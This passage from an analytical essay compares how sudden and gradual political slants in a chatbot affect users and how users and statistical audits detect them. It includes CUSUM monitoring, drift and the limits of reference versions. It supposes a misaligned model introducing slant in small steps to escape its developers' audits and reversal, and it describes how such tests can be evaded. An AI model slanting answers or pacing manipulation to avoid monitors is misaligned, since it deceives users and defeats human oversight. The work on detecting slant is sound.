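These results give some support to premise 2, but every participant read the message immediately before the conversation, as part of a paid study. In the British experiment, 97.8 percent of those who saw the plain label could recall it afterwards. Outside a study, news of a slanted chatbot reaches some users days later, and most of them may have forgotten it by the time they next ask about taxes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect of a disclosure may weaken as people get used to it,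 and that it depends on the operator telling the truth about its instructions.

Suppose the owner leaves the 0.6 SD tilt in place all year, for 7.2 SD-months of exposure. If every user discounted half of it, 3.6 would remain, slightly less than the 3.9 from an undetected gradual campaign. But if only 30 percent of users heard about the slant and discounted half of it, about 6.1 would remain. More than nine in ten would have to hear about it, and keep it in mind all year, to reduce the sudden slant to the level of the gradual one.

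Partisanship may also limit how much noticing a slant protects people. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people only that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. They didn't test telling people that it leaned towards their own party, which could easily leave trust unchanged or raise it. If so, news that an assistant has turned against the estate tax would mostly put supporters of the tax on guard, and undecided people would have less reason to be wary because they have less at stake.

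Discounting what an assistant says also does harm when the assistant is right. The chatbot in that experiment was truthfully correcting mistakes about economics, and the warnings made people less likely to accept the corrections. A scandal over slant could likewise make users less willing to believe a provider's assistant when it tells them true things they don't want to hear. Orchinik and Rand did not find a significant fall in general trust in AI after their warning, so a carefully worded warning may avoid some of this harm.

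### Users who leave

There is no good study of whether people abandon an assistant because of its politics, but the experiments offer hints. DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message lowered people's willingness to let an AI challenge their views again by 0.20 SD, and their general trust in chatbots by 0.10 SD. Both effects are small and come from one short conversation. In the British experiment, people who had read the bot's instructions wrote slightly more messages than those who had not (3.4 against 3.0), so they were not quick to leave. But they were being paid, and the researchers point out that people in a real campaign could ignore the bot from the start.

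Grok's usage grew in the months after its scandals. SpaceX, which now includes Musk's AI business, reported about 89 million monthly users of Grok features at the end of 2025 and 117 million at the end of March 2026, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March*. In November 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) put paid weekly users of the company's Grok Bot at 800,000 and reported that Musk complained about the cost of serving them. This is weak evidence because the figures begin months after July 2025, so they would miss people who left that summer, and they don't show how many more users Grok would have had without the scandals. Many people also use Grok only because it is part of X.

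ChatGPT may be a better guide, because it has kept growing despite a perceived lean. In the rating study that also included Grok, more than 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left on 18 of the questions. The raters had to look for slant, which ordinary users don't. Still, complaints about left-leaning chatbots have been common for years, and ChatGPT's weekly users nearly doubled between April 2025 and February 2026.

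That isn't surprising, because people also use an assistant to write emails, fix code and plan meals, and giving it up over what it says about the estate tax means losing that help too. DiGiuseppe and Robison do mention a new boycott movement on the American left, "QuitGPT", but they connect it with AI companies' campaign donations rather than with anything the chatbot said about politics.

Users leaving also changes who remains. The users most likely to quit a newly conservative assistant are committed liberals, whom it would have struggled to persuade anyway. Those who remain will include people who like the new answers and many who never think about the slant. Some may like a misleading assistant more than an honest one, as an experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) suggests. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, they instructed chatbots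 to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. With a version of GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed, people rated the bot that argued for the theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and their trust in AI rose more. The participants had chosen theories they already half believed, so part of this is probably the pleasure of hearing that they were right.

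### What a reversal leaves behind

If the provider reverses the slant after three days, the answers return to normal at once, but this does not undo any effect on people who asked about the estate tax in the meantime. Two large studies show how quickly such effects fade.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, collected 76,977 responses from UK adults who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. One month after a persuasive conversation with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. Roughly a third of the effect remained after more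 than a month.

So most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within weeks, which supports the premise that a short-lived slant does limited damage. It also means that a slant has to be continuous to keep people's opinions shifted. But a third of the effect remains, so if a three-day slant moved the people who asked about the tax by three points, about one point of that shift would remain a month after the company had apologised.

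A provider could try to correct people as well as stop misleading them, and this worked very well in the conspiracy experiments. The altered GPT-4o raised people's belief in their chosen theory by 13.6 points out of 100. Participants then read that the AI might have used fabricated information, and confirmed that they understood this. Next they talked to a fresh copy of ordinary GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation, including the hidden instructions, and told to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. When the persuader was an unaltered GPT-4o, the correction left belief 3.2 points below where it had started.

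That is close to an ideal correction, because it came within minutes, reached every affected person, and dealt with exactly what that person had heard. A provider that stores conversations could do something similar by messaging everyone who had asked about the tax during those three days about the answer they received. A press release would reach fewer people and wouldn't address their individual answers. Costello and colleagues did not test a correction that arrives days or weeks later, so it's unclear how much the delay would matter.

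Slant is also hard to correct because there may be no false claim to rebut. In another of these experiments, GPT-4o had to use only accurate arguments. It still raised belief in the conspiracy theories by about 4.6 points, roughly a third of its effect when it was allowed to invent evidence, partly by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. To correct an answer that opened with the family farm and left out the revenue, the provider would have to supply the missing half of the argument. Users might well see that as the company pushing them the other way.

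### A slant that only has to outlast the decision

The premise that being noticed limits a slant's effect fails most clearly when the slant is brief and timed to a decision that people make once and cannot reverse. Someone who wants to defeat an estate-tax referendum needs people to oppose the tax only until they vote, so the fading and the corrections come too late to help. If persuasion faded at a constant rate and 39 percent remained after 30 days, only about 6 percent would be gone after two days. The decline may well be faster at first, but that would be a reason to start the slant closer to the vote.

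A sudden slant also has to be detected faster than a gradual one, although a mild slant would probably take much longer to establish than a chatbot's praise of Hitler. If the slant starts 48 hours before the polls close, the company has only that long to gather the evidence, agree on what it means and act. If the owner is behind the slant, even perfect detection leads only to a news story, which most voters may not see in time.

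The number of votes a slanted assistant could move depends partly on how many people ask it about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of US adults said they were doing so in a mid-October Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults. That is much lower than the 39 percent of voters who in February had called it at least somewhat likely. Within that 8 percent, 40 percent had asked for suggestions on how to decide their vote and 71 percent had checked whether something they had heard elsewhere was accurate, according to *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다* (Lee, 2026). The fact-checking matters here because a slanted assistant can also affect how people judge information from other sources.

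Experiments around elections give a rough idea of the size of the effect per person. Among more than 2,000 Americans, a conversation with a bot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump moved preferences by a couple of points on a 100-point scale, David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American for *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The shifts were larger in Canada and Poland, and largest on the Massachusetts ballot measure, where most voters presumably had weaker opinions beforehand. The effect on an estate tax referendum would be closer to the Massachusetts result.

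These people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out. Based on the disclosure experiments, that knowledge should have weakened the effect, so an unannounced slant might have a larger one. But the bots argued as hard as they could for several rounds, whereas a slanted assistant only shifts the emphasis in its answer to one question.

In a referendum with a million voters, suppose that 8 percent use chatbots for election information, that a quarter of those ask in the last two days, and that the slant changes the vote of 3 in every 100 who ask. That comes to 600 votes, and since each switch moves a vote from one side to the other, the margin changes by 1,200, or 0.12 percentage points. This would decide only a very close vote. The change is proportional to each of the assumed shares, though, so if four times as many people asked, the margin would move by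 almost half a point. The calculation also assumes that a single assistant answers everyone, which probably overstates the steering actor's reach.

The same is true of some decisions besides votes. During a bank run, depositors who ask an assistant whether their money is safe may act on the answer within the hour. In a war or an epidemic, a government might want public support for one particular week. Someone who controlled the assistant's answers at such a time could influence people more in two days than through a year of subtle slanting.

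If the press exposes a brief slant before the polls close, the exposure may hurt the side the slant was meant to help. The participants in the British experiment who read the bot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. An owner caught doing this could face new laws and would find users warier the next time. These consequences mostly come afterwards, however, and somebody who cares enough about one election may accept them. A rogue employee with a day's access to the prompt, or a government in its last week before an election, might hardly consider them.

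### Which sudden slants limit themselves

Premise 2 holds if the slant is conspicuous, the people in charge did not want it, and nothing irreversible happens in the first few days. The provider then has the motive and the means to reverse the slant, and most of the persuasion fades within weeks. A careful employee, or a misaligned model that expected its developers to go back to an earlier version, would therefore have good reason to avoid a sudden slant.

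Being noticed limits a sudden slant much less when the assistant's owner introduces it. The evidence from Grok is that an owner under pressure will drop whatever is too embarrassing to defend and may bring back the rest within days. The main protection is then that users discount the assistant's answers, which can cut the effect by a quarter to a half among people who have just heard about the slant but doesn't reduce it among people who haven't. Few users seem to leave. Such an owner has little reason to introduce the slant gradually, and could announce it, as Musk did, and present it as an improvement.

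Being noticed also does little to limit a slant that has already affected users' decisions by the time the public hears of it. This applies on the eve of a vote and in the first hours of a crisis, whoever is responsible. Someone trying to steer a single decision would choose a sudden slant, because a gradual one would spend months influencing people who had not yet started to think about the question.

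## Whether people notice a change made in small steps

An employee or a misaligned model that expects the provider to reverse a sudden slant has a reason to introduce the slant gradually, provided that people don't notice the small steps. Users, journalists and staff caught most of the known sudden changes. Whether they would also notice a slant that grows by 0.05 SD a month depends on what they compare the answers with.

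### A standard that moves

The usual explanation for why people miss slow change is that they judge a thing against its recent past. Someone who reads a slightly harsher answer on the estate tax in April than in March accepts it, and April's answer then shapes what they expect in May. Each new answer therefore stays close to what they expect, however much the answers have changed overall.

Suppose a user judges answers against the average of the previous three months' answers. If a campaign adds 0.05 SD of slant each month, the answers are never more than about 0.1 SD beyond that average, even in the twelfth month, when they are 0.6 SD from where they began. If a single release adds the whole 0.6 SD, the answers are 0.6 SD beyond the average in the first month, 0.4 in the second and 0.2 in the third, and by the fourth the user expects the slanted answers. A moving standard therefore hides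 gradual slant throughout and gives people only a limited time to notice sudden slant.

This only works on users who have read enough earlier answers on the subject to expect anything in particular.

### Pictures that change slowly

Psychologists have tested slow change most directly with pictures. Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000), in *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, showed people photographs in which one object appeared, disappeared or changed colour. Some people watched the first version fade into the second over 12 seconds. Others saw the first version for about 11 seconds, then a grey screen for a quarter of a second, then the second version. Everyone knew something would change and looked for it, then clicked where they thought it had happened. The table gives the share of changes that people found and the share that other people located by guessing from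 a single picture.

| How the change happened | Object added or removed | Colour changed |
|---|---|---|
| At once, in full view | 97% | 92% |
| Gradually, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| At once, behind a brief grey screen | 57% | 41% |
| No change shown, people guessed | 16% | 20% |

An instant change in full view makes a flicker that draws the eye. Fading the picture slowly removes the flicker, which accounts for the large drop from the first row to the second. But a grey screen hides a sudden change about as well as a slow fade does. For objects, the difference between the fade and the grey screen could have been due to chance. For colours, people did slightly worse with the fade, but the difference only just reached statistical significance, with 12 people in each group.

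The colour result is probably the better guide to slanted answers, because a half-changed colour looks natural, and so does an answer on the estate tax with half the intended slant. An object that has half faded out is see-through and looks wrong.

Users of an assistant are like the people who saw the grey screen. Days or weeks pass between one question about taxes and the next, and the provider changes the model in the meantime, so nobody sees the answer change. The fair comparison for a chatbot is therefore between 31 and 41 percent, and the 92 percent figure doesn't apply. A gradual slant might be a little harder to notice than a sudden one, but most of the concealment comes from the gap between conversations.

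Simons and colleagues also describe a woman in a pilot study who realised that the slow changes were not catching her attention, so she began to memorise the picture at the start, close her eyes and open them at the end. This turned a slow change into a sudden one. A tester does the same by keeping an assistant's old answers to compare with its new ones.

### Misconduct that grows slowly

Watching a picture is very different from judging whether an answer is fair, and for the latter people often cite an experiment on dishonesty. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in photographed jars of pennies. Each jar held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates rose by 40 cents a round until they reached $14. For the rest, they stayed at $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. Participants earned money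 for approving an estimate, but first had to sign a statement that they believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, people who had seen the estimates rise slowly approved 52 percent of them, and those who had seen a sudden jump approved 24 percent. Participants were paid for approving estimates, so some may have noticed the inflation and approved anyway. In a follow-up, another 74 people went through the same process and then estimated the jars' contents themselves, with pay for accuracy. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, and those who had seen the jump guessed $10.23, which suggests that the slow rise had shifted what they believed.

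This result does not appear to be reliable. If it were, it would be the best evidence that small steps escape notice, because it compares small steps with one jump to the same end point. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website that records who handled the data in Francesca Gino's joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of one of the studies and that it did not confirm the result. He said that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims", no longer stood by them, and had never had the raw data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a register of replication attempts, lists one failed replication of the paper and no successful ones. A failed replication doesn't show that people notice slow misconduct, but it leaves the question about as open as it was before 2009.

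Other experiments on gradual wrongdoing have had mixed results. *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (Köbis and colleagues, 2017) reports four in which people could offer bribes in a game. According to Scientific American's *Leaping into Corruption*, each participant played a chief executive bidding for a contract. Some could first invite an official to a banquet, which won them half of all tied bids, and then offer a trip to Paris, which won them every tie. Others could offer only the trip. Severe bribery was more likely when the opportunity came all at once, even though the payoffs were the same. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) reports six experiments on repeated cheating, in which gradual change made it easier for people to slide into continuous cheating.

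Both papers study what people are willing to do themselves. They would be relevant if an owner asked employees to slant the answers, since the employees might balk at one large request or at a series of small ones. They provide little evidence about the users, who read those answers but have no part in the wrongdoing.

### Weather that stops being news

The best evidence that people's standards shift in everyday life comes from what they post about the weather. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, from March 2014 to November 2016. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with its 1981 to 1990 average and counted posts about the weather. Unusual cold in a cold season drew extra posts at first, but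 no longer did in counties that had had such cold for more than five years in a row. The pattern was consistent with people judging temperatures against the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the most recent of those years counting most.

People had stopped commenting on the unusual temperatures but had not gotten used to them. Moore and colleagues also scored the mood of posts that did not mention the weather, and unusual temperatures still worsened it after five to ten years of exposure. If slant works the same way, users could stop commenting on a harsher tone about the estate tax even though it still affected them.

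They then applied this moving standard to climate projections for the century with high emissions. The warming was very large compared with the fixed average for 1981 to 2010, but barely above zero compared with what people would by then expect, and about a quarter of years would seem cooler than normal. The calculation is the same as in the example of the user with the three-month memory, but it uses an actual estimate of how people form expectations.

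The weather study is limited evidence for gradual slant. It counts posts, and people may stop posting about cold winters because they are old news, while still knowing that the winters have changed. It also measures the effect of repeated exposure, which would make a sudden, lasting change in temperature unremarkable too. The adjustment in the study took five years. If users took as long to adjust to an assistant, then at the end of a twelve-month campaign they would still be comparing its answers with something close to the original. Someone who uses an assistant every day presumably adjusts much faster than someone who experiences the third week of January once a year, but nobody has measured how fast.

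### Users whose AI tool changed without notice

One experiment changed the AI model behind a tool without telling users, though the tool was not a chatbot. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2025), 252 people used face-recognition software to search for matches to portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each run at random on either Microsoft's 2017 model or its 2021 model. From the second search on, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous search.

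People correctly judged whether the model had changed in 48.9 percent of 1,764 comparisons, about as often as they would have by chance. They said it had changed 57 percent of the time when it had and 62 percent of the time when it had not.

Participants could easily have told the two models apart by the number of results. The older model returned 378 per search on average and the newer one 20, and the screen showed the counts for both searches side by side. Participants instead went by how accurate the results seemed, which varied from portrait to portrait with either model. Only one portrait appeared twice, so nearly every comparison was between searches for different portraits, whether or not the model had changed.

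The switch affected people who could not detect it. They rated the newer model as more accurate (34 versus 18 on a scale from −100 to 100), spent less time on each search when using it, and were more likely to declare a match. This was partly because the newer model found better matches.

Mohanty and colleagues then gave ten regular users of a Civil War photo site a button that switched between the two models, and asked them to keep a diary for two weeks. Most could now state a preference. They chose the newer model for 54 photographs, the older for 27 and both for 19. But one user saw little difference between the models, and users gave conflicting explanations of how they differed.

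Every change in the experiment was sudden, so it can't show whether small steps hide a change better. It does support Kröger and Barkett's point that a person cannot easily tell a real change from a model's ordinary variation. It also suggests that many complaints about a changed assistant will be false alarms, which makes it harder for a company to recognise the true ones. No published experiment seems to have slanted a chatbot's political answers at different speeds and asked users whether anything had changed. Users mostly miss the bias in experiments with biased writing assistants, but those experiments hold the bias constant.

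### What a chatbot user can compare

Most users of an assistant have even less information than the people in the portrait experiment, who at least knew that the model might change. Someone who asks about the estate tax only once, when a parent dies, would miss the 0.6 SD tilt whether it happened overnight or over a year.

Even a careful user with a perfect memory would learn little from asking twice, whether the tilt is sudden or gradual. If they compare one answer from before a sudden tilt of 0.6 SD with one from after it, the later answer will be the harsher of the two about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if nothing had changed. After a single step of 0.05 SD, the figure is 51 percent.

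Newcomers have no habits for a gradual campaign to exploit. ChatGPT's weekly users nearly doubled between April 2025 and February 2026, so at least four in nine of the people using it that February had not been weekly users ten months before. New users judge an answer on the estate tax by newspapers, their own views or a rival assistant's answers, so a tilt of 0.6 SD looks the same to them whether it was introduced suddenly or gradually. A slow campaign also gains nothing against journalists who put the same questions to several chatbots, as the *Washington Post* did in mid-2026. They can notice that an assistant has moved far from its rivals, unless the rivals have moved too.

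Many assistants also keep a user's past conversations, so somebody who suspects a slant can ask an old question again and compare the two answers, much as the woman in the pilot study compared the start of the film with its end. The size of the difference they find depends on the total change in slant, however small the steps were. But people rarely look through old conversations without a reason, and a sudden change is more likely to give them one.

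### Small steps and crowds

For a single user, then, the size of the slant relative to the usual variation in answers matters much more than how quickly it is introduced. Simons and colleagues' results for colours are consistent with a small additional effect of making the change gradually.

Speed matters more when many users compare their experiences. A sudden 0.6 SD tilt more than triples the number of polemics against the tax overnight. If complaints rise in proportion, users see others complaining in the same week and can connect the complaints to that week's release. GPT-4o's users noticed its flattery together, over one weekend. In the gradual version, the number of polemics grows by 10 to 12 percent a month, which a busy week of tax news could easily match. It eventually reaches the same level, but no single week stands out, so users can't easily trace the change to a release.

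The evidence on human observers therefore supports the premise that people miss small steps, but it also weakens the claim that they would notice a mild slant of the same total size introduced all at once. Someone who feared detection only by individual users would do better to introduce the whole slant on the first day, which would give nearly twice as much exposure over the year as a gradual one. Going slowly helps only against observers who would catch the jump, such as a crowd that complains in the same week or a test that scores hundreds of answers at a time.

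## How tests detect a sudden change and a slow one

An auditor who scores hundreds of answers can detect a shift that no single user would notice. The auditor might be a team inside the company, a regulator, or a university group that queries the assistant through its API. The auditor catches a sudden tilt of 0.6 SD almost at once. If the same tilt is spread over twelve monthly steps, whether the auditor detects it depends mainly on which earlier version each release is compared with and how much the answers change when nobody is steering them.

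### A slant score and its error

As in the earlier example, raters score the assistant's answers about the estate tax from 0 to 100. The raters can be people or, far more cheaply, another language model with written instructions. A release's slant score is how far its average rating is from an earlier version's, in SDs. The raters should not know which release an answer came from. Their instructions also need to cover omissions, because an answer can be polite about the tax without mentioning what it funds.

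If the auditor collects 800 answers with a spread of 1 SD, their average will typically differ by chance from the average of unlimited answers by about 1/√800, or 0.035 SD. This typical distance is the standard error. The difference between two releases, with 800 answers each, includes the chance error in both averages, so its standard error is √(1/800 + 1/800), or 0.05 SD.

If the auditor raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds three standard errors, here 0.15 SD, an unchanged assistant would set off a false alarm in about one audit in 370, or once in 31 years of monthly audits. With a threshold of two standard errors, it would set one off about every two years.

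These figures assume that each answer is independent, which often overstates the evidence. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured changes in traits such as a model's willingness to be shut down, using six paraphrases of each question. Answers to paraphrases of the same question were similar, which raised the variance of a comparison by up to a factor of three. The number of different questions therefore matters more than the number of answers. Kaplan also asked both versions the same questions and compared the answers in pairs, which cancelled out differences between questions. If half the variance in the estate-tax scores came from the questions, pairing would cut the standard error from 0.05 to 0.035. The examples below leave out both corrections.

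### The previous release or a reference version

A sudden tilt of 0.6 SD puts a new release 12 standard errors from the previous version on the day it comes out. The auditor would almost certainly detect it, and even 50 answers from each release would be enough to reach the threshold.

A single step of 0.05 SD puts a release one standard error from the previous one. An audit that only compares each release with the one before it has a 2.3 percent chance of raising an alarm at each step. Over twelve steps, the chance of at least one alarm is about 24 percent, so about three in four campaigns would reach the full 0.6 SD without an alarm.

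In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose a statistic to expose silent changes in what a system agrees to do. They sort what the system does with each request into outcomes, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a person, and measure the share of requests whose outcome differs between one version and the next. They point out that the statistic cannot detect a change in an answer's content if the outcome stays the same. An assistant that answers every question about the estate tax both before and after a tilt would therefore score zero, however large the tilt.

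The auditor could instead sort answers into "for" and "against", but a step of 0.05 SD would move only about two answers in a hundred across the old midpoint. The next comparison would use the new position as its baseline and again show a shift of about two in a hundred.

An auditor can detect a gradual change by storing 800 answers from before the campaign and comparing every later release with them. The expected difference is 0.05 SD at the first release, 0.10 at the second and 0.15, the alarm threshold, at the third. The chance of an alarm is 50 percent at the third release, 84 percent at the fourth and 98 percent at the fifth.

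This test takes no more work than a comparison with the previous release, because the auditor only has to keep the old answers. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set of questions and a fresh one, and the persistent set makes such a long comparison possible.

An auditor who has no old answers can ask more questions instead. With 7,200 answers from each release, a step of 0.05 SD would reach three standard errors even when the auditor compares a release only with the one before it. Collecting that many answers is feasible, but the steering actor could halve the steps, and the auditor would then need 28,800 answers from each release.

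### When the answers also drift

In the example so far, the answers have moved only when somebody slanted them. Suppose each release also brings natural drift of 0.05 SD in a random direction, as large as the deliberate step. The 0.05 is only an assumption, and the size of real drift would have to be measured.

After *n* releases, the deliberate slant totals 0.05*n* and the drift typically totals 0.05√*n*. Combined with the sampling error of 0.05, the drift gives an uncertainty of 0.05√(*n* + 1), so the slant's score is *n*/√(*n* + 1). At the third release the score is 1.5, instead of the 3 it would be without drift. It is 2.8 at the ninth and passes 3 at the tenth.

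Asking more questions barely helps. With unlimited answers, the sampling error disappears and the score after *n* releases becomes √*n*, which reaches 3 at the ninth release. The auditor would know exactly where the answers stood each month but still could not tell whether somebody had moved them there, because each release adds only one observation of movement. Comparing each release with the previous one would give a score of about 0.7 with 800 answers, and at most 1 with any number of answers.

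The sudden slant remains easy to see. Its score on release day falls from 12 to 8.5, still far above the threshold.

Drift also makes a reference version less useful as it ages. If the auditor froze the reference a year before the campaign began, the uncertainty would reach 0.25 SD by the end of the twelve steps, and the full tilt of 0.6 SD would score only 2.4. Under these assumptions, the campaign reaches a score of 3 only if the reference is no more than three releases old when the first step arrives. A sudden slant introduced two years after the freeze would also score 2.4 against the old reference, but 8.5 against the previous release. An auditor therefore needs to compare each release with both the previous one and an older reference, and preferably with several references of different ages, though each extra comparison adds some false alarms.

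### How much exposure each test allows

The table compares how much users are exposed to a detected slant before the company removes it. It assumes that the auditor tests each release on the day it appears, an alarm comes when the expected score reaches 3, and the company removes the whole slant four days later, about as quickly as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

| Slant and test | Release at which the alarm comes | Exposure (SD-days) |
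|---|---|---|
| Sudden, 0.6 SD | First | 2.4 |
| Gradual, against a reference version, no natural drift | Third | 5.1 |
| Gradual, against a reference version, natural drift of 0.05 SD | Tenth | 69.5 |
| Gradual, against the previous release only | None within the year | 117 |

The sudden slant runs at 0.6 SD for four days before the alarm, a total of 2.4 SD-days. If the reference does not drift, the gradual slant runs at 0.05 SD for a month, 0.10 SD for another month and 0.15 SD for four days, a total of 5.1 SD-days. If the reference drifts, the alarm comes after nine full months.

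When the assistant doesn't drift on its own and the auditor uses a fresh reference version, a gradual campaign delivers only about twice the exposure of a sudden one, so going slowly loses most of its advantage. Natural drift raises the ratio to 29, and an auditor who compares only neighbouring releases allows a ratio of 49. Premise 3, that small steps escape tests, is therefore close to false for a well-designed audit of an assistant that otherwise stays still, but close to true for an assistant that drifts as much by itself as the steering actor moves it.

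These are expected values, and a real campaign could be caught a few releases earlier or later. The first two rows also depend on testing at release. If the auditor tested at the end of each month instead, the sudden slant would deliver more than the gradual one. It would run for 34 days and deliver 20.4 SD-days, while the gradual campaign would deliver about 9.6 if the company held back the next release after the alarm.

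Reversing the gradual campaign would probably take longer than four days. A company that finds a sudden slant can restore last week's version. If tests detect a gradual slant at the tenth release, the company would have to give up nine months of improvements or find and remove the slant by further training. It would also have much weaker evidence for that decision, with a score just above 3 rather than 12.

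### Adding up evidence over time

A steering actor who knows the threshold can keep the slant below it. If there is no natural drift, a slant held at 0.10 SD has an expected score of 2 against the reference in every audit, and each audit has about a one-in-six chance of raising an alarm. The auditor loses information by judging each batch of answers alone. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, make this criticism of the Shewhart chart, a factory quality-control test that compares only the latest measurement with a limit.

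The statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the running-sum test (CUSUM). The auditor chooses a tilt *d* to look for and keeps a total that starts at zero. Each answer changes the total by *dx* − *d*²/2, where *x* is the answer's distance in SDs from the reference average, counted as positive in the direction of the tilt. This change is the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer is with the tilt than without it. If the total falls below zero, the auditor resets it to zero. The test signals a change when the total reaches a limit.

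Without a tilt, each answer lowers the running sum by *d*²/2 on average, so the sum stays near zero. With a tilt of *d*, each answer raises it by *d*²/2 on average, so small pieces of evidence accumulate. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose average shifts by 0.1 SD after the 500th observation. Nobody could see the shift in a plot of the points, but the running sum crossed a limit of 2 after another 60 observations. Detecting so small a shift usually takes longer. A limit of 1 would have caught the shift sooner but also raised a false alarm at observation 112.

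In 1971, Gary Lorden worked out how good this trade-off can be. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, he measured false alarms by the average wait until one occurs, and delay by its average in the worst case, over every possible moment of change and everything the auditor might have seen before it. For an average of *g* answers between false alarms, a limit of ln(*g*) is high enough. Since the total climbs by *d*²/2 per answer, it takes about 2 ln(*g*)/*d*² answers to reach that limit. Lorden showed that, as *g* becomes very large, no other test has a delay smaller by any fixed percentage.

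The running sum improves most on single audits when the shift is small. JMP's *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from a maker of statistical software, gives the average number of audits needed to detect a lasting shift, with the shift measured in standard errors of one audit. For a shift of one standard error, the three-standard-error rule takes 44 audits and the running sum takes 10. For half a standard error, they take 155 and 38. For three standard errors, the three-standard-error rule is slightly faster, at 2 audits against 2.6.

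Suppose the auditor spreads the 800 monthly questions evenly, about 27 a day, and accepts one false alarm per 300,000 answers, or about one every 31 years. Lorden's formula gives the following detection delays for a slant that starts at full size and stays constant.

| Size of lasting slant | Answers before the alarm | Days | Exposure before the alarm (SD-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 SD | 70 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
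| 0.3 SD | 280 | 10.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 SD | 2,500 | 95 | 9.5 |
| 0.05 SD | 10,100 | 378 | 18.9 |

The detection delay scales as 1/*d*², where *d* is the size of the slant, so exposure scales as 1/*d*. A slant one-twelfth as large delivers twelve times as much exposure before detection. A smaller slant therefore takes longer to detect even if the assistant never drifts and the auditor uses an efficient test.

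The formula somewhat exaggerates the difference in exposure because it gives only the leading term. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives a more exact version that subtracts a constant from ln(*g*). The correction matters most for small shifts. With a standard refinement, the delay is about 4,000 answers, or five months, for a shift of 0.05 SD and about 55 answers for one of 0.6 SD. The smaller slant then delivers about six times the exposure of the larger one instead of twelve.

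The auditor also has to choose *d* in advance. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explain that a test tuned to small shifts reacts slowly to large ones, and vice versa. A running sum tuned to 0.6 SD rises, on average, only if the real slant exceeds 0.3 SD, so it would be nearly useless against a lasting slant of 0.05 SD. One tuned to 0.05 SD would need about 440 answers to catch a sudden slant of 0.6 SD, which would take 16 days instead of less than three. Running both tests takes little extra work, because they can use the same answers.

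The reference average must be accurate as well. If it comes from only 800 answers, it may be off by 0.035 SD, and a running sum tuned to 0.05 SD would gradually accumulate that error into a false alarm, or the error would hide a real slant. Since the auditor collects the reference only once, it makes sense to collect a large one. Forty thousand answers would reduce the error to 0.005 SD.

### A slant that keeps growing

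In a gradual campaign, the slant grows while the auditor collects evidence. Liang and colleagues calculate the detection delay for such changes by adding up the evidence expected from each answer. For a bell curve, the expected evidence from an answer is half the square of the shift at that moment. The alarm is expected when the sum reaches ln(*g*).

If the slant rises by *a* SD with every answer, the evidence from the *i*-th answer is *a*²*i*²/2, and the total after *n* answers is about *a*²*n*³/6. Setting this total equal to ln(*g*) gives a delay of (6 ln(*g*)/*a*²)^(1/3) answers.

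A slant that grows by 0.05 SD a month, with 800 answers a month, grows by 0.0000625 SD per answer. With the same false-alarm rate, the formula gives a detection time of about 2,700 answers, or 101 days. By then the slant has reached 0.17 SD and users have received about 8.4 SD-days of slant, compared with 1.6 for the sudden slant.

If the steering actor halves the slope of a gradual slant, the delay before the alarm grows by 59 percent, but exposure over that time rises by only 26 percent because the slant is weaker throughout. By comparison, halving the size of a constant, lasting slant doubles the exposure.

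This calculation assumes the auditor knows the shape of the slant, which is unlikely. Liang and colleagues also analyse a test that estimates unknown features of the change from recent data. As false alarms become very rare, its delay approaches the same limit, but their proof covers types of change the auditor specified beforehand.

Tests that accumulate evidence over time can miss a slant that fades soon after it starts, because it may not supply enough evidence for an alarm. At 27 answers a day, a slant of 0.6 SD that lasts 48 hours yields 53 answers, which supply about three-quarters of the evidence needed. An auditor worried about a slant just before a referendum should ask 800 questions a day that week, which would make the expected delay before an alarm about two hours.

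Natural drift limits the running sum, as it does the other tests. If the answers drift by 0.05 SD at each release, a sum tuned to 0.05 will eventually raise an alarm even though nobody is steering. Raising the alarm threshold only delays this. The auditor has to count drift as normal, and detection then takes nine or ten releases again.

### Tests on actual models

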